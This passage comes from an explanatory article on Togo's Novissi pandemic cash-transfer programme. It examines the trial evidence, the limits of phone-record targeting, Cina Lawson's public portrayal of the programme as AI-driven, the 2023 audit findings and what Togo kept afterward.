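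The gains were small, but the payments totaled only $65 to $77.50. Other pandemic transfers of similar or larger size had comparable effects. Far larger payments in Kenya, worth $404 to $1,525 after adjusting for local prices, had raised food security by 0.26 standard deviations. The Togo interviews took place within about two months of the last payment, so they don't show how long the benefits lasted.

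The effects on food security and mental health were larger in Savanes, where most of the recipients lived. People there also received the government's one-off payment in February 2021, whichever trial group they were in. The researchers considered whether the two payments had worked together, and whether curfews or local prices could explain the difference, but reached no firm conclusion. Women did not benefit detectably more than men, even though they received about 15 per cent more money.

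### Could phone records have replaced the interviews?

The team also tested whether phone records could measure the programme's benefits in addition to choosing its recipients, which would have been much cheaper than thousands of interviews. They trained models to predict food security, mental health and the other outcomes from phone use, then compared the predictions for people who had and had not been paid.

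The predictions mostly missed the gains. The May 2021 interviews showed an estimated effect on food security of 0.06 standard deviations. The estimate was −0.003 with a model trained on the survey from before the payments and 0.005 with one trained on the May 2021 interviews. The second model detected a small improvement in mental health, but the evidence was borderline.

The models could not predict these outcomes well for anyone, whether or not they had received the money. Before the programme, phone records accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in the proxy means test but only 0.2 per cent of the variation in food security. Aiken and colleagues suggest this is partly because phone records are good at showing where people are. Poverty in Togo is concentrated in certain places, but food shortages and distress are spread more evenly, so knowing a person's canton does little to predict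 them.

The payments also changed phone use very little. The researchers left mobile money records out of the main analysis because the payments themselves would show up in them. Without those records, a model trained to predict who had been paid had an AUC of about 0.52, barely better than chance. The AUC rose to 0.998 when the researchers included them.

In the version published in the *Journal of Development Economics* in 2025, Aiken and colleagues report that they got estimated effects similar to the survey's when they combined the predictions with outcomes from interviews held after the payments. This approach still requires interviewing people by phone.

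## How has Lawson presented Novissi as a model, and does the record bear it out?

Cina Lawson has described Novissi to foreign audiences in much the same way since at least 2021. She says the government built the programme in days, paid people without face-to-face contact, reached a quarter of Togo's adults and used artificial intelligence to find the poorest, and that other states can learn from it. Each claim is true of some part of Novissi. But over the years the parts have been conflated, and machine learning is now often credited with payments it had nothing to do with.

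### How the story changed

In a 2021 interview with GovInsider, Lawson distinguished between the two phases. She said the platform had selected people in the towns by profession and location, and that the algorithms came later, for the villages. She put the rural payments at $8 million for almost 139,000 people. That is about $58 each, less than the $65 to $77.50 that every rural recipient was due, probably because some payments had not yet been made when she spoke.

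The International Monetary Fund's magazine interviewed Lawson in March 2022. *Technology-Driven Development* (Behsudi, 2022) reports totals for the whole programme ($34 million, more than 920,000 people) but adds that a $10 million grant from GiveDirectly supported 140,000 of them, so a careful reader could work out how much of Novissi was the rural phase.

At an investment conference later in 2022, Lawson told Bloomberg that Novissi was a programme to send cash "to the poorest individuals". She gave the 25 per cent and $34 million figures, then went straight on to the two algorithms. "Based on this methodology", she said, Togo had been able to pay these people. She mentioned neither the occupation rule nor GiveDirectly. Listeners would have concluded that software picked a quarter of the adult population, but it picked only about one in seven recipients. Most of the rest qualified by occupation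 or location, whether or not they were among the poorest.

She also told the conference that about 1.6 million people had registered, and that some went unpaid because they lived in areas without restrictions on movement. That explanation leaves out the many villagers in eligible cantons who registered successfully and got nothing because their phone numbers were not on the model's list.

Journalists have made the same mistake. *Lessons from Togo on using technology to improve lives* (Cheney, 2023) opens with machine learning and then reports that Togo "has since distributed" $34 million to 920,000 people, which makes the whole payout sound like a result of the algorithm. That wording is the reporter's, not Lawson's, and the article later describes selection by profession and location and gives GiveDirectly's share correctly.

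By October 2026 Lawson was presenting Novissi entirely as an AI project. She presented it in Seoul, at a World Bank summit on AI and digital technology, as one of four Togolese showcases. The World Bank was a friendly host, having backed the programme's rural phase. According to allAfrica's *Cina Lawson à Séoul pour le Sommet mondial sur l'IA* (2026), Togo cites Novissi as an example of AI serving the most vulnerable. A sponsored article published after the summit, allAfrica's *De Lomé à Séoul, un mois d'octobre décisif pour le numérique togolais* (2026), says Novissi identified the most vulnerable by digital means and paid them, but does not mention the programme's phases.

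The subtitle of the case study that Lawson wrote with World Bank staff, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Deliver Shock-Responsive Social Protection*, has the same problem. The urban phase responded to a shock without using AI, and the rural phase used AI mainly to find people who had long been poor. The abstract is more exact, describing machine learning as a way to prioritise the rural poor.

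### Ten days, two minutes, no contact

The claim about speed holds up best, at least for the urban phase, although the first day was chaotic. *Togo / Le programme Novissi vanté en Corée du Sud* (NK, 2026), a hostile article on a Togolese news site, quotes Lawson as saying that her team had planned for 2 million registrations a day and got 11 million attempts on the first, which blocked the server. Other accounts put the attempts at around 4 million, so she may have been counting every time anyone dialled.

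Togo built the first version of Novissi in ten days, but that version was a payment system with a simple eligibility rule. The machine-learning version took about four months to prepare, and rural registration opened almost seven months after the first urban payments. That is still far quicker than building a social registry, but slow for an emergency response.

Lawson told Bloomberg that people received a third of the minimum wage in less than two minutes. People who qualified did receive transfers that quickly, but she somewhat overstated the amount. Urban recipients got roughly a third of the minimum wage per month, in two instalments, and rural recipients got between a fifth and a quarter.

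Behsudi reports that the programme dealt with recipients entirely digitally, from registration to payment. People still met in person to get help with the menus, withdraw cash or share SIM cards. But Novissi removed the queue at a government office, which in April 2020 was probably the most dangerous part of the process.

It also removed any check on who was holding the phone. Lawson has stressed that the voter card was a biometric ID, and that a government needs such a card to be sure it is paying real and separate people. Cheney goes further and describes citizens registering with biometric identification, which can include fingerprints and facial scans. But the text menu could not read fingerprints, so the platform could distinguish one card from another but could not detect when a husband had registered his wife's card.

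### Did the AI find the poorest?

Lawson told GovInsider that the method works because wealthier people often make more calls and use more mobile data. This explanation is easy to grasp but mostly misses how the model worked, since it relied most heavily on location. Her phrase at the Bloomberg event, "determine the poorest individuals", overstates the method's accuracy, because it missed just over half of them in the researchers' simulation. Cheney similarly writes that the researchers generated the phone numbers of people who earn less than $1.25 a day, when they had only predictions.

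Lawson also told the conference that Togo was "the only country in the world" able to pay people based on AI during the pandemic. That claim is hard to test because it depends on what counts as AI and how much a payment must rely on it. Within Togo, the description fits only the rural phase of Novissi.

Her account of how the work began is more modest. She told the Devex summit where Cheney heard her speak that nobody knew how long the pandemic would last, so the government had to be careful about whom it paid. She contacted Esther Duflo, a Nobel laureate and co-founder of the research network J-PAL, who introduced her to the Berkeley researchers. Lawson then spent every Thursday afternoon for a year on calls with them. She described GiveDirectly's money as a sort of demonstration, before the finance ministry was ready to "pay out people based on AI".

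This admission is important for anyone treating Novissi as an example of government by algorithm, because the state did not use the model's list to allocate its own transfer budget. Even in February 2021, with the rural phase already running, it chose recipients in Savanes by location alone, a conventional rule that was reasonable for a lockdown.

According to Behsudi, the government also aimed to prevent a rise in the national poverty rate. The randomised trial cannot show whether the government succeeded, because it did not cover the urban phase, and most of the people who had lost work to the lockdown lived in urban areas.

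### The audit

Criticism inside Togo has focused on how the money was spent. In early 2023 the Court of Accounts, which audits public spending, released a report on the government's pandemic response fund. According to Africanews, the fund spent 108 billion CFA francs (€165 million) in 2020, some of it on things with no direct link to Covid-19. The auditors found no trace of an order for 31,500 tonnes of rice on which the Ministry of Commerce had spent €13 million. They also reported that some cash transfers had gone to ineligible people.

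NK lists four findings on Novissi itself:

- Officials transferred money to the accounts of the two phone companies, Togocom and Moov Africa Togo, in a way that did not comply with decree 2020-053.
- They did not follow the decree's procedure for accounting for the money.
- They paid some expenses without a legal basis.
- They did not apply article 13 of the decree.

The decree dates from 2 July 2020, almost three months after the first payments. That may be what the auditors meant by spending without a legal basis, though NK does not explain. NK also reports that the court wrote to Lawson without result, and that she later defended herself before the National Assembly but convinced few people. The article's author, who signs as Kokou Agbemebio, calls the programme an unpunished scandal and finds it ridiculous that Togo presents it abroad as a success.

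All four findings are about how officials moved and accounted for public money, and none mentions the rural phase or the algorithm. The payments NK describes are the 11.3 billion francs that went to 566,567 people in Greater Lomé and Tchaoudjo, about a tenth of what the fund spent that year. Auditors of the fund's 2020 spending would have had little reason to examine the algorithm, because the rural phase had been running for only two months when the year ended and GiveDirectly sent its money straight to recipients.

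The auditors' finding about ineligible recipients measures whether people met the program's rules, not how well Novissi found the poor. A fairly comfortable dressmaker in Lomé met the urban rule, and a farmer whom the model wrongly estimated to live on less than $1.25 a day met the rural one. Both payments would pass an audit, but researchers studying targeting would count the farmer's as a mistake.

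The government replied on 9 February 2023. Africanews reports that it was "delighted" that the court had found spending on health and response measures "compliant, regular and sincere". It argued that extreme urgency could lead to ineligible spending, and that the court had not established embezzlement or fraud. This is a fair answer to opposition politicians who alleged theft, including the member of parliament Gerry Taama, who called the report proof of embezzlement. But it does not answer the findings on Novissi, because officials can break a decree without stealing, and the court acknowledged in the passage the government quoted that some spending may have been ineligible.

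Global Voices' *Reports on Covid fund management show scale of corruption in Africa* (2023) quotes a tweet by the opposition politician Nathaniel Olympio, who counted 39.4 billion francs of irregular spending in a fund of 183.5 billion. The English translation gives the irregular sum as €39 billion, but it was about €60 million. On 13 February, eleven associations and movements called for a judicial inquiry.

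### What Togo kept

Lawson told GovInsider in 2021 that the government meant to make Novissi the main channel for the state's cash transfers. The plans for Novissi's largest successor, a wider safety net, support her claim about the payment system. The World Bank is putting $100 million into the safety net, and Cheney says the goal is to send cash to the 1.8 million people in Togo who live in extreme poverty.

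The World Bank's *Togo Social Assistance Transformation for Resilience Program Fiduciary Systems Assessment* (2023) describes how payments should be made. The president's office authorises payments to a list of eligible people. The national identity agency matches each person's electronic ID to a mobile money account and issues the payment list. The treasury then pays the phone companies through the Novissi platform, and a community development agency spot-checks recipients.

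This chain does not include the phone-based selection. The plan is to collect social and economic data on households for a registry. Togo had no such registry in 2020 and used the phone model in its place. In Savanes, the later nationwide scheme has also relied on census data and field checks. Togo seems to have treated the algorithm as a stopgap, although the programme does not come across that way in Seoul. Treating it as a stopgap is sensible, because survey-based methods did much better in the researchers' own national simulation.

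In the assessment, dated four months after the audit, the World Bank also rated the overall risk to the programme's money as "Substantial", though it judged that the financial systems would be adequate once the government had made a set of required changes. Agence Togo Digital, the state's digital agency and one of three bodies due to run the programme, had no board of directors, internal audit unit or procurement specialist, and had never produced financial statements. The World Bank also did not think the national audit institution had the skills to audit the programme, and wanted a private firm to do it for the first two years.

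The identity system has taken longer than Lawson hoped. In 2022 she told Bloomberg that a biometric ID for all citizens would launch by the end of that year, and that everyone who enrolled would also get a SIM card and a mobile money account. Providing these would remove two of the barriers that kept people out of Novissi. In May 2023 the identity agency still had no board, although a decree required a board to approve its budget and hiring plans.

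Lawson had also said that the ID system would record people's employment status and profession, which she called crucial for targeting aid. This information would help in another urban lockdown, but using it in villages would mean returning to targeting by occupation, which she had found useless there.

Togo's government has since used machine learning for other purposes. The Fund for Innovation in Development's *Inside the Togo AI Lab* (2026) traces the lab, which Lawson's ministry runs with Berkeley, to a Novissi "pilot" in 2020. The lab's staff of about forty forecast maize and sorghum yields, track coastal erosion on satellite images, and recently helped choose the site of a hospital in northern Togo by comparing population, travel distances, existing clinics and poverty. None of the projects described in the article involves choosing who gets cash. The fund pays for some of the lab's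 work, so its article is naturally favorable.

One of the lab's newer projects does address a weakness of Novissi, which is that many people who couldn't read struggled with its *855# menus in 2020. In October 2026 the lab began collecting recordings and translations in Ewe, Kabiyè and Moba, the first of 50 national languages, so that people can eventually use public services by speaking. The three-year programme is meant to help those who can't read, according to allAfrica.

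### Has the method travelled?

Lawson told Bloomberg that she wanted the platform and the method to be a public good, and that many African governments had asked how to do the same. She acknowledged that some countries have no biometric ID to show that each recipient is a separate person, and that some governments are reluctant to use phone records at all. The International Budget Partnership's *Togo's Gender-Sensitive Cash Transfer Program*, one of a series of briefs on good practice for other countries, also promotes Novissi, presenting it as an early attempt at a "basic universal solidarity income". Novissi was never universal, so that description would mislead a government budgeting for a similar program.

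Tests abroad make the phone-based part of Novissi look more like a fallback than a first choice. In the Bangladesh study by Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, phone-based targeting found 32 per cent of the poorest households and a proxy means test found 52 per cent, according to Pritadrajati's *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?* (2026). That gap is wider than in the national simulation for Togo. A government that already has a decent registry has little reason to copy the rural phase, though it might suit one that has only phone records and a map.

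Pritadrajati also doubts that better prediction is enough, because people may change their behaviour to stay eligible. Indonesia made cash transfers in 2005, 2008 and 2013, and in the later rounds it ranked households partly by employment status and occupation. In the year after those rounds, employment fell by about 2 per cent and formal employment by around 8 per cent, mainly because fewer recipients moved into formal jobs. The effects were short-lived. Households near the cut-off may have feared that a registered job would disqualify them from the next payment. An algorithm that nobody understands could weaken this effect, because people would not know what to change, or strengthen it, because they might turn down opportunities as a precaution.

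Togo avoided the problem in November 2020 because the model used phone records from before registration opened, so applicants could no longer alter them. A permanent programme would not have that protection. If people heard that using mobile data made them less likely to be paid, some would presumably use less of it or buy a second SIM card.
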